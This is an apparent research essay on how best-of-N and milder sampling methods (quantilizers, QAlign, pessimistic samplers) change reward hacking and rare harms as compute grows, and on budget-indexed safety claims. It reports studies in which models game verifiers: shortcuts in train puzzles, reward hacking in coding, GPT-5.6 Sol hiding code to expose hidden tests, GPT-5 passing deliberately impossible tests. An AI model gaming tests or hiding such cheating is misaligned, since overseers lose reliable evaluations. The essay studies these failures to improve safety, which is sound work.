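Experiments confirm that training on a flawed proxy can make exploits more common. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains. The model is given descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and must find a rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A simple verifier checks whether the proposed rule labels the given trains correctly. A model can pass this check without finding a rule, by listing which trains go east. To detect this shortcut, the researchers rename all the trains and cars and run the check again, which a real rule still passes but a list of names fails.

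They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model identically except for the verifier. With the simple verifier, the simple score and the score on the renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250, after which only the simple score kept rising. After 500 steps, the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle, but it isolates the effect of the proxy well.

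Exploits also became more common when researchers trained models to program. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks led to reward hacking in all four models. The instructions described three possible exploits, and some versions forbade using them, which delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Best-of-N would need at least 25 drafts to raise the rate that much, even if the proxy always ranked exploits highest.

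Such training may mostly make a model better at finding answers it could already produce. *Aletheia* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that reached this conclusion and also found that training can narrow the range of reasoning a model uses. If the conclusion is right, training is less likely to create entirely new dangers. But it can still make a rare exploit common, because the model can already produce it.

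### How safe is the base policy of a coding agent?

The argument for weak search assumes that the base policy is rarely harmful. This assumption often fails in one respect for current coding agents, because they exploit tests even when no outer search selects for that behavior.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half of the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR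 did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Because METR did not vary the search budget, the evaluation does not show whether more search leads to more cheating. METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see. It would worry more if a future model showed much less cheating, because that model might have learned to hide it.

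*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating more directly by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions. An honest agent can't pass such a test, so every pass is a cheat. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of realistic software tasks, although its instructions were to stop if it found a faulty test. At that rate, the cap on best-of-N reaches 100% with two drafts, so it gives no protection.

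Impossible tasks are extreme, so these percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. On a set of short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest ones. An agent's base policy therefore includes its prompt, and a safety estimate made with one prompt may not hold for another.

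### Does more reasoning or more attempts increase cheating?

Zhong and colleagues also tested repeated attempts. When they allowed up to ten submissions, with a report on the failed tests after each one, average cheating on the realistic tasks rose from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%. The increase in cheating is small, and it could come from the extra attempts, the error reports, or both.

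Letting the agents stop and ask for human help had a much larger effect. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. An agent that can only keep trying may cheat because it has no other way to end the task, so a better stopping rule can matter more than a smaller budget.

The most direct test of longer reasoning comes from the train puzzles. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and in it they can try and reject many ideas. From outside, this is a single sample. Helff and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same 1,000 puzzles at three settings of reasoning effort, with one answer per puzzle:

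| Reasoning effort | Tokens used | Puzzles truly solved | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 million | about 55% | 0 |
| Medium | 4.9 million | about 68% | 32 |
| High | 13.1 million | about 80% | 84 |

With more reasoning, the model solved many more puzzles honestly, but when it failed to find a rule, it became much more likely to use a shortcut. It used one on about 40% of the puzzles it didn't solve at high effort, compared with about 10% at medium effort. N was 1 throughout, so the extra reasoning would not have counted toward a limit on the number of samples.

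Outsiders can't see what the effort setting changes inside the model, and it may affect more than the length of the reasoning. A larger model did not take more shortcuts. The full GPT-5 took 4, while GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, took 368. Models took none if, as far as the researchers could tell, they had not been trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Longer reasoning may therefore be dangerous mainly in models that have already learned to exploit a verifier.

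The evidence on task difficulty is mixed too. In the train puzzles, nearly all the shortcuts occurred on the harder half. But Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks, perhaps because cheating in a complicated program also takes work. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for coding agents, found no significant overall trend in cheating over time and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. But models that solved more problems generally cheated less, so the decline might only mean that the models now cheat on harder tasks instead.

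## Sampling methods designed to stay mild as compute grows

A developer can keep best-of-N mild by fixing N at a small number, but then cheaper computing brings no benefit. Some newer methods let the developer set the number of drafts separately from how strongly to favor high scores.

Sampling methods stay mild as compute grows only if they approach a fixed distribution near the base policy. With these methods, more drafts only make the approximation more accurate. Best-of-N, by contrast, returns the output with the highest proxy score when given unlimited drafts.

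### A quantilizer with more samples

To approximate a 0.1-quantilizer, the mail assistant can draw N drafts, rank them by score, and send one at random from the top tenth. Let k = qN be the size of this top group. Each draft in the group has a 1/k chance of being sent, and on average N × p(y) of all N drafts are copies of output y. The probability of sending y is therefore at most N × p(y)/k, or p(y)/q. The quantilizer's cap of 1/q holds for every N.

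With 100 drafts, the assistant sends a false refund about 10% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-100. The rate is still 10% with a million drafts.

Extra drafts also soon stop helping much. The average score quantile is 0.909 with 10 drafts and 0.946 with 100, and it cannot exceed 0.95 unless the developer reduces q.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 0, every draft has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches plain best-of-N. If λ stays fixed while N grows, the output distribution approaches

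p(y) × exp(λ × score(y)), rescaled to add up to 1.

This is called a tilted distribution. It is also the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of weight β = 1/λ. Suppose the shop's scoring program gives plain replies 0, apologies 0.5 and false refunds 1. With λ = 2, the share of false refunds approaches 4.3% as the assistant writes more drafts.

Khalaf and colleagues point out that the two settings can be hard to choose, and propose a variant with only one. Their method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of outputs, μ + 1 on average, and returns the best. If scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted distribution with the same average score. But increasing μ uses more compute and selects more strongly, so best-of-Poisson approaches the proxy's maximum as best-of-N does.

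They also describe HedgeTune, a procedure that uses a sample of outputs with known true rewards to find the value of N, μ or λ at which true reward peaks. It assumes that true reward has a single turning point, which is not true for every proxy.

### QAlign: a chain of revisions

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, reach the same tilted distribution by revising one answer repeatedly. Their method, QAlign, works as follows:

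1. The language model writes an answer.
2. The program picks a random position in it, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. If the new answer scores higher, the program usually accepts it. If it scores lower, the program may still accept it. The exact probability is the smaller of 1 and exp((new score − old score)/β) × (old length/new length).
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 from the current answer.

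With β = 0.5, for example, the program accepts an equally long answer that scores one point lower about 14% of the time. These downward moves keep the chain from settling on the highest-scoring answer it can find.

Once the chain reaches the tilted distribution, the acceptance rule makes moves between any two answers equally frequent in both directions, so the distribution stays the same. The probabilities of the rewritten text cancel out of the rule, so the method needs only a model that can continue text and a program that scores the result.

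If scores span a range of 1, the density-ratio cap of exp(1/β) from KL-penalized training also holds at every step of the chain, because the chain starts at the base policy and no step can increase the largest ratio between the chain's distribution and its target.

Best-of-N resembles a tilted distribution whose β falls as the number of drafts grows. Faria and Smith derive an approximate formula for this β, assuming that scores follow a bell curve near the top. For scores with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives a β of about 0.42 for 100 drafts, 0.27 for 10,000 and 0.21 for a million.

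In the first QAlign experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 4,096 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a reward model trained for this task scored them. Best-of-N did better than QAlign at first, but as compute grew, its error rate rose while QAlign's kept falling. On altered versions of the problems, where the reward model was less reliable, QAlign only matched a majority vote that ignored the scores.

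A second experiment used a general reward model and five benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. With 1,024 samples per question, average accuracy was:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5% |
| Majority vote weighted by score | 59.2% |
| Plain majority vote | 62.3% |
| Majority vote, after preference training | 65.6% |
| QAlign | 67.1% |

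Part of QAlign's lead over best-of-N probably comes from voting. QAlign returns the most common answer in the chain or, for open-ended text, the answer that overlaps most with the others. The score-weighted vote is a fairer comparison because it targets the same tilted distribution, and QAlign beat it by 8 points. The preference-trained model was slightly better than QAlign on three of the five benchmarks.

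Voting also affects safety. A vote over a long chain will almost never choose a harmful reply that has a probability of 2% under the tilted distribution, but it will nearly always choose a wrong answer that has a probability of 51%. The cap on the density ratio applies to a single answer from the chain, not to the winner of the vote. Faria and Smith chose β so that the program accepted about half of the revisions, which makes the sampling efficient but has no particular connection to safety.

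### The pessimistic sampler

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, designed a sampler that limits chi-squared divergence, which measures how much density ratios vary. This divergence equals C − 1, where C is the average squared density ratio under the base policy. Huang and colleagues use half this value. Squaring gives very large ratios much more weight than they have in KL divergence.

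Their sampler has three steps:

1. It draws N outputs, scores them, and finds a cutoff c at which the average of max(0, (score − c)/β) is 1.
2. It draws N new outputs and goes through them in order. It accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, (score − c)/β), so it never accepts an output that scores below the cutoff.
3. It returns the first output it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the base policy.

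With enough drafts, the output's density ratio is max(0, (score − c)/β), where c is the cutoff. Above the cutoff, the ratio rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially. For the mail assistant's three kinds of reply and β = 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.26, and the share of false refunds approaches 7.4%.

The theory depends on how much a search can magnify the proxy's errors. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy on ordinary outputs of the base policy. The average error on the search's outputs equals the average of (density ratio × error) over the base policy's outputs, which is at most √C × ε by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

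For best-of-N, C can be as large as N, so the limit grows as √N × ε. If ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.1 with 100 drafts and reaches 1, the whole scale, with 10,000. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N loses roughly this much.

They compare the pessimistic sampler with any good policy one might wish to match. If C* is that policy's value of C, the sampler falls short of its true reward by at most a constant multiple of

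ε√C* + βC* + ε²/β

The second term is the loss from staying close to the base policy, and the third is the loss from exploiting the proxy's errors. With β = ε/√C*, all three terms are equal. The sampler then loses at most a constant multiple of ε√C*, while any method that only draws and scores outputs loses at least a quarter of ε√C* in the worst case. If scores run from 0 to 1, the sampler needs somewhat more than 1/β drafts, and drawing more does not weaken the guarantee.

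The guarantee is useful only if the base policy produces good outputs often enough. This requirement is called the coverage condition. If one draft in 1,000 is correct, a policy that always returns a correct draft has C* = 1,000. With ε = 0.01, ε√C* is about 0.32. If only one draft in a million is correct, C* is 1,000,000 and ε√C* is 10, which is too large to be informative on a scale from 0 to 1.

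In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the pessimistic sampler's accuracy did not fall. The pessimistic sampler's proxy score also stopped rising after a certain number of drafts. Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but the term describes only its guaranteed minimum performance. They acknowledge that actual performance can fall as N grows if it starts above that minimum.

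### Caution: a better score but the same maximum

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the pessimistic sampler too conservative because it penalizes all unusual outputs alike, including good ones. Their method, called caution, instead corrects the reward model's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts an answer's features badly, the answer is probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable. Caution subtracts a multiple of this prediction error from the reward and returns the answer with the highest corrected score.

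They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 answers per question. "Peak" is the best accuracy at any N:

| Benchmark | Reward only, peak | Reward only, N = 512 | With caution, peak | With caution, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

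The small network learned only from school mathematics, so the improvement on the other two benchmarks is encouraging. But selecting by the prediction error alone worked even better on those two, with 11.9% and 22.1% at N = 512, so including the original reward model made the results worse there.

Caution reduces overoptimization, but it does not limit how far the search can go. It still selects the highest-scoring of N samples, so the cap on its density ratio is still N. Accuracy also fell from its peak on all three benchmarks. An output that fools both the reward model and the small network would become more common as N grows. Caution may be very useful for improving accuracy, but it offers no guarantee against rare harms.

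### What each limit allows

To compare the methods, we can set each so that the highest-scoring output becomes ten times as likely as under the base policy when scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1. The last column shows how large the density ratio could become with the same setting if scores had some other distribution on that range:

| Method | Average score | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest possible ratio |
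|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.3 nats | 9.0 | 10 |
| Pessimistic sampler, β = 0.02 | 0.93 | 1.8 nats | 5.7 | 51 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.91 | 1.4 nats | 4.3 | 10 |
| Tilted distribution, λ = 10 | 0.90 | 1.3 nats | 4.0 | about 22,000 |

At the same density ratio, the quantilizer gets the highest average score, as its optimality theorem implies. The tilted distribution has the lowest KL divergence, but its cap is much weaker. If nearly all outputs scored close to 0, a rare output that scored 1 could become about 22,000 times as likely. The pessimistic sampler's cap grows only in proportion to 1/β.

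A developer might instead limit a divergence directly, without specifying the method. Suppose the limits are a density ratio of 10, a chi-squared divergence of 9 or a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, which are the values for the 0.1-quantilizer. The most that a harm's probability could rise to is:

| Probability under the base policy | Density ratio limit | Chi-squared limit | KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
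| 1% | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 32% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |

Under a KL limit, making the harm 10,000 times rarer in the base policy only reduces its worst-case probability from 64% to 20%. A KL limit may be adequate for controlling average quality, but it gives weak support for claims about rare disasters.

### A bound that does not depend on N

The chi-squared column follows from a bound by Wachi and colleagues, who apply pessimistic sampling to outputs that have passed a safety filter. Here κ is the share of passing outputs that are unsafe, w is an output's density ratio relative to the distribution of passing outputs, and U is 1 for unsafe outputs and 0 for safe ones.

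Selection changes the unsafe share by the average of (w − 1) × U. Since w averages 1, subtracting the constant κ from U makes no difference, so the change is also the average of (w − 1) × (U − κ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of (w − 1)² times the average of (U − κ)². The first average is C − 1 and the second is κ(1 − κ). Therefore:

unsafe share after selection ≤ κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

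For their sampler, C − 1 is at most the range of the scores divided by β. They clip scores to a fixed range, so an extreme score can't push C − 1 above this limit. N does not appear in the bound.

The bound does not correct the filter's own mistakes, so if selection changes nothing, C is 1 and the unsafe share is still κ. The bound can also be loose. In the language-model experiment, the unsafe share for a single draft was 9.1%. With κ at that value, even a chi-squared divergence of 1 would allow an unsafe share of up to 38%.

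Pessimistic sampling can also be less safe than plain best-of-N when the reward model ranks answers well. The Skywork model usually ranked safe answers higher, and the sampler made less use of that ranking because it selects less strongly. With 256 drafts, 8.7% of the sampler's answers were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. The sampler did protect against the Beaver model, which tended to favor unsafe answers. Its share of unsafe answers stayed closer than best-of-N's to the share among randomly chosen passing answers.

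### When a KL limit fails completely

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a more serious problem with KL limits when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, so huge errors are rare but not extremely rare.

They prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and almost no KL divergence from the base policy. The trick is to produce outputs with enormous errors a small fraction of the time. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, and a policy raises it to 10/t:

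| t | Base probability of a larger error | New probability | Density ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 100,000 | 1.06 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 10 million | 0.15 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 1 billion | 0.02 nats |

In each row, the average proxy score rises by about 15, because larger errors offset their lower frequency. The KL divergence approaches zero while the density ratio grows without limit. Almost all outputs are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes despite the higher proxy score. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

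This trick doesn't work when the errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve. If the errors are also independent of true quality and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also study picking at random among outputs above a score threshold. If errors in the score are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality returns to the base policy's level as the threshold rises, because a very high score then almost always comes from a huge error. A quantilizer with a very small q therefore brings no benefit in this case, though its cap on harm still holds.

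Light tails aren't sufficient either. In one of their examples, true quality follows a bell curve, and only outputs of ordinary quality have noisy scores. The noise also follows a bell curve, with mean zero. At very high thresholds, nearly all the selected outputs are ordinary ones with large positive noise.

It is unclear how much of this applies to current reward models. When the researchers used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have taken 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. But they tested only two reward models and could not search every possible text.

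The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training might not find them. A bounded score rules them out, but a bound can also cause harm. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Soft selection in the robot study

Khattar and colleagues tried soft best-of-N on the simulated robot arm with 75 candidates per decision and a faulty verifier. They tried four levels of sharpness, where a higher number means stronger selection. For each kind of error, the table gives a setting that did better than plain best-of-N:

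| Verifier error | Sharpness | Safe completion, plain → soft | Violations, plain → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm too weak | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Simulated arm too responsive | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Errors in object positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

The gains are modest, and no single setting was best on both measures for every kind of error. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes, so the fall from 7.8% to 5.2% means about 16 fewer episodes with a violation. These results come from favorable settings among the four tried, so chance may explain part of the improvement. The softest setting lost most of the benefit of searching.

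### Is mildness worth its cost?

In April 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it did not expect limited optimization to be cost-effective, because it restricts a system's capabilities uniformly. The limit applies to brilliant solutions as well as dangerous ones. If the base policy solves a problem once in 10,000 drafts, a 0.1-quantilizer returns a solution at most once in 1,000 decisions, however much compute it uses. Best-of-10,000 sampling returns a solution 63% of the time if the proxy ranks solutions above all other drafts.

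One reply, familiar from quantilizers, is that many tasks need little filtering. If one draft in ten is good enough and the proxy ranks those drafts highest, a 0.1-quantilizer loses almost nothing.

Defenders can also point out that the guarantee depends on restricting all unusual outputs equally. To exempt only the good ones, a developer would need a reliable way to recognize them. Caution uses a second learned signal to try to do this, and its accuracy improves in its tests, but it no longer has the cap.

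The restriction may not reduce performance when the proxy is poor. On the five benchmarks, QAlign was far more accurate than best-of-N with the same number of samples. The fairest comparison would be with best-of-N at its best N, which is often small and takes little compute. Limited methods are most attractive when nobody knows the best N.

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, proposes loosening the limit on optimization as the proxy becomes more accurate. The limit would then sacrifice less performance as proxies improve. The pessimistic sampler's best setting, β = ε/√C*, follows this pattern, since halving the proxy's error also halves β. Developers could use extra compute to improve the scoring program instead of generating more drafts.

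The proxy's quality is hard to measure on the rare outputs where errors do the most harm. Suppose the proxy is perfect except for a harmful output with a base probability of one in a million, which it rates 1 instead of 0. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.001. With C* = 4, the formula gives β = 0.0005, which allows a density ratio of up to about 2,000 and a harm probability of up to 0.2%. That risk may be acceptable for a false refund, but not for a catastrophe. For severe harms, the developer would have to set the limit based on the worst errors the proxy might make.

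## Should a safety claim name a compute budget?

A quantilizer's limit on harm stays the same however many candidates it draws, but with best-of-N sampling and most coding agents, the risk depends on the search budget. A claim that such an assistant is safe is therefore incomplete unless it names a budget. A developer could claim that the chance of harm per decision is at most δ for budgets up to N. For example, the email shop might claim that at most one reply in 1,000 reveals another customer's address when the assistant draws no more than 1,000 drafts per email.

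### What it takes to prove such a claim

Let h be the probability that a single draft is harmful. Best-of-N selects a harmful draft with probability at most N × h, so a developer who knows nothing about how the scoring program ranks harmful drafts needs h to be at most δ/N to guarantee that this probability is no higher than δ.

To show this by random testing, the developer draws n independent drafts and checks that none is harmful. If the true rate were h, this would happen with probability (1 − h)^n, which falls to 5% at about n = 3/h, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Substituting δ/N for h gives a test of about 3N/δ drafts for 95% confidence. With δ = 0.001:

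| Deployment budget N | Highest acceptable base rate of harm | Harmless test drafts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The number of drafts a developer must test grows in proportion to the deployment budget. If one of the tested drafts is harmful, the developer needs about 4.7 million drafts instead of 3 million to support the same claim for N = 1,000.

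Checking test drafts is harder than generating them. A shop that answers 10,000 emails a day and generates 1,000 drafts for each already produces 10 million drafts a day. But if a person needs a minute to check each test draft, checking 3 million would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An automated checker is faster, but if it always misses one kind of harm, testing more drafts won't reveal that harm.

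The developer could also test the whole system by running it 3,000 times at N = 1,000. This generates the same 3 million drafts, but the developer checks only the 3,000 selected replies. The system can pass this test even when h is above δ/N, if the scoring program usually ranks harmful drafts low. However, the result covers only one scoring program and one budget. It doesn't cover even smaller budgets, since the filtered language model with the Skywork reward model was less safe with one draft than with 256. A test of the base rate covers every budget up to N and remains valid if the developer replaces the scoring program.

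Both tests assume that the test emails resemble the real ones. For a busy system, δ = 0.001 is also a weak standard, because it allows the shop ten leaked addresses a day. To expect at most one a year, the shop would need to test about 11 billion drafts. Random testing can support claims about moderately rare harms, but the developer needs other evidence for very rare ones.

### The case against relying on a budget

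*Omni Test*, a version of the omnipotence test, objects to any safety argument that depends on what a system cannot find out or do. It accepts that people may estimate a system's real limits, but says these estimates should not be "load-bearing premises of an agent's safety", which is how a budget-indexed claim uses the budget N.

Under the test, a search for something harmful also counts as a bug, even if the designers strongly expect it to find nothing. If the shop's scoring program ranks leaked addresses first, best-of-N is effectively a search for leaks, and a small N only makes that search likely to fail.

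Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares AI safety to computer security, where defenders have to think about how someone could make a system fail. A limit on N could fail if engineers raise it, users rerun the system or agents start searches of their own.

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant discusses two kinds of robustness besides staying safe as a design becomes more powerful. A design is robust to scaling down if it fails gracefully when it is weaker than expected. It is robust to relative scale if its safety doesn't depend on two of its parts being similarly powerful. His example is a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the first part becomes much stronger, it may find plans that exploit the second part's weaknesses.

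Best-of-N can fail in the same way, because raising N strengthens the search while the scoring program stays the same. The commenter adamShimi doubts that relative scale is as fundamental as the other two, since developers often train both parts by the same method. But a developer can increase N tenfold by changing one setting, without retraining anything.

### The case for stating one

Every test and every deployed system has a finite compute budget. A developer who reports that an assistant caused no harm in testing has shown this only for the budgets tested. Naming those budgets adds no assumption to the claim and lets the reader see when the evidence stops applying.

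A budget is also easier to enforce than most safety assumptions, because a program can count drafts and stop at 1,000. No program can check, for example, that a reward model is accurate on every possible output.

The omnipotence test is too strict to guide many practical choices. If the proxy ranks even one very harmful output first, best-of-4 and best-of-4-million both fail the test, although the shop still has good reason to prefer best-of-4.

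The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Omni Test* accepts limits based on a system's actual powers as a second line of defense. For example, a metal enclosure could block radio signals from an AI already designed not to seek unapproved communication. Arbital likewise recommends building fallbacks that designers do not plan to rely on. A cap on N fits this role well. If developers build a system that is not robust to scale, Garrabrant wants them to at least realize it, and stating N makes this explicit.

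The objection is much stronger when the budget is the only safeguard. Doubling N by mistake may be tolerable if the harm is a leaked address, but not if it is a catastrophe. A safer design would stop at the tested limit and wait for approval. *Omni Test* similarly recommends pausing whenever a system gains a capability that nobody has checked.

### Samples, tokens, computing operations or density ratios

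The harm bound for best-of-N uses the number of independent samples, which is easy to count but doesn't include any search within a sample. In the train puzzles, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts with more reasoning, although it gave only one answer per puzzle.

A count of tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes, includes this reasoning, but a high count may only mean that the task is large. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* predicts that the compute an AI system needs will grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task it can complete. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar pattern in *More compute, more capability*. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and billions on one that takes a week. A budget of 50 million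 tokens would therefore allow a lot of search on a short task and might not be enough to finish a long one.

Using more tokens also doesn't always increase selection. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organize scattered information, combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra tripled token use and changed the average score by at most half a point. Using the reference answer to choose the best of the three raised the score by 4.5 points. The extra runs contained better answers, but the system needed a good way to recognize them. *InfoOrgBench* also warns that token counts from different agent programs are not fully comparable.

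Counting computing operations (FLOPs) would cover the scripts an agent runs as well as the language model itself. But the same number of operations can support very different amounts of search, depending on the algorithm. A limit chosen for one model also can't simply be applied to another, because models differ in how much compute went into training them. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using about 25 times as much compute when the model runs.

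Stating the budget in money is convenient because money covers many kinds of resources. METR (2026) recommends including all costs, such as the cost of running an experiment, in a review of ways to measure capability. But a fixed spending limit allows more compute whenever computing gets cheaper.

The harm proof uses the density ratio, but nobody can measure that ratio directly, and it may have no useful limit for an agent that revises its own work or selects at every step.

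A sensible claim might therefore combine several of these, deriving the risk from a density ratio where the method allows it and enforcing the limit by counting samples, tokens and computing time. The count has to include those used by anything the agent starts. Arbital suggests that an agent with a mildness setting θ might be allowed to build another agent if that agent is also θ-mild. Limiting the first agent's drafts doesn't ensure that the second agent is mild.

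### When users control the budget

The company that runs a system may not control how much search takes place. Suppose it offers best-of-4 and has shown that each reply has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. A user who requests 250 replies could have up to a 22% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. If the user keeps only the reply that another program scores highest, that choice draws on 1,000 drafts. If that program scores drafts the same way as the company's, the result is best-of-1,000.

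The budget in a safety claim should count every draft that contributes to a decision, no matter who requests it. A company can limit requests per account, but users can open several accounts or share their results. If the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot enforce any limit on people who run the model themselves.

This matters most for deliberate misuse. An ordinary customer's ratings may sometimes favor a harmful reply, but someone looking for dangerous instructions will try to select harmful replies every time. If that person can recognize a useful answer, the worst-case formula 1 − (1 − h)^N becomes a realistic estimate of their chance of success. The estimate may be too low if the attacker also changes the request after each failure.

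In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) recommend studying both ends of the compute budget range. Results with large budgets indicate what well-resourced groups could do, and results with small budgets indicate what people with less money could do.

### How evaluators treat compute in practice

AISI has moved towards reporting results for several budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so many users could afford it.

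In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the post's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million could wrongly conclude that the model was below a danger threshold.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, extended this research to seven benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Larger budgets helped substantially in several areas, and newer models usually scored higher with them. But on a set of difficult medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the budget that evaluators typically use. The researchers call on evaluators to report capability as a function of compute and to compare models at matched budgets.

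AISI's estimates of time horizons show how much the budget can matter. The longest cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time were about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours long with 50 million. The trend in time horizons among models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. In May 2026, AISI stated the limit of 2.5 million tokens alongside its estimate of how quickly these horizons double.

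In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia also varied the budget, testing two models with limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. They checked how often the token limit caused a failure.

METR describes a common alternative, which is to raise the budget until the score stops improving and report that score. METR's original work on time horizons used token limits high enough to reach a plateau. But this method only works if there is a plateau. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

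The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU AI Act. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognize that risk assessment should consider the computing resources available when people use a model, partly because these can affect how well safety measures work. Their safety frameworks must describe when they will run additional, lighter evaluations, which they may define by inference compute, among other variables. A developer could, for example, test a model again before allowing ten times as much reasoning, but this would not set a maximum compute budget.

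The code's appendix on evaluations requires developers to test models with methods that match the capabilities of likely misusers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists adapting test-time compute among the code's examples. Its comparison of eight developers found reports of flexible token limits in cyber tests, and tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that gave results across five attempts. These practices make it harder to underestimate a model, but a result across five attempts is little evidence of what a user could achieve with 5,000.

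### Capability and safety need different measurements

Most of this work measures what a model can do with more compute. A safety claim about search needs evidence of how often the system does harm as compute grows, and harm can change with compute differently than capability does.

In one of McFadyen and colleagues' two main settings, the program showed the model whether each submission was correct and stopped after the first success. In this setting, the share of solved tasks can't fall as the budget grows, because a solved task remains solved. With an imperfect scoring program like the shop's, the harm rate can rise or fall as the budget grows.

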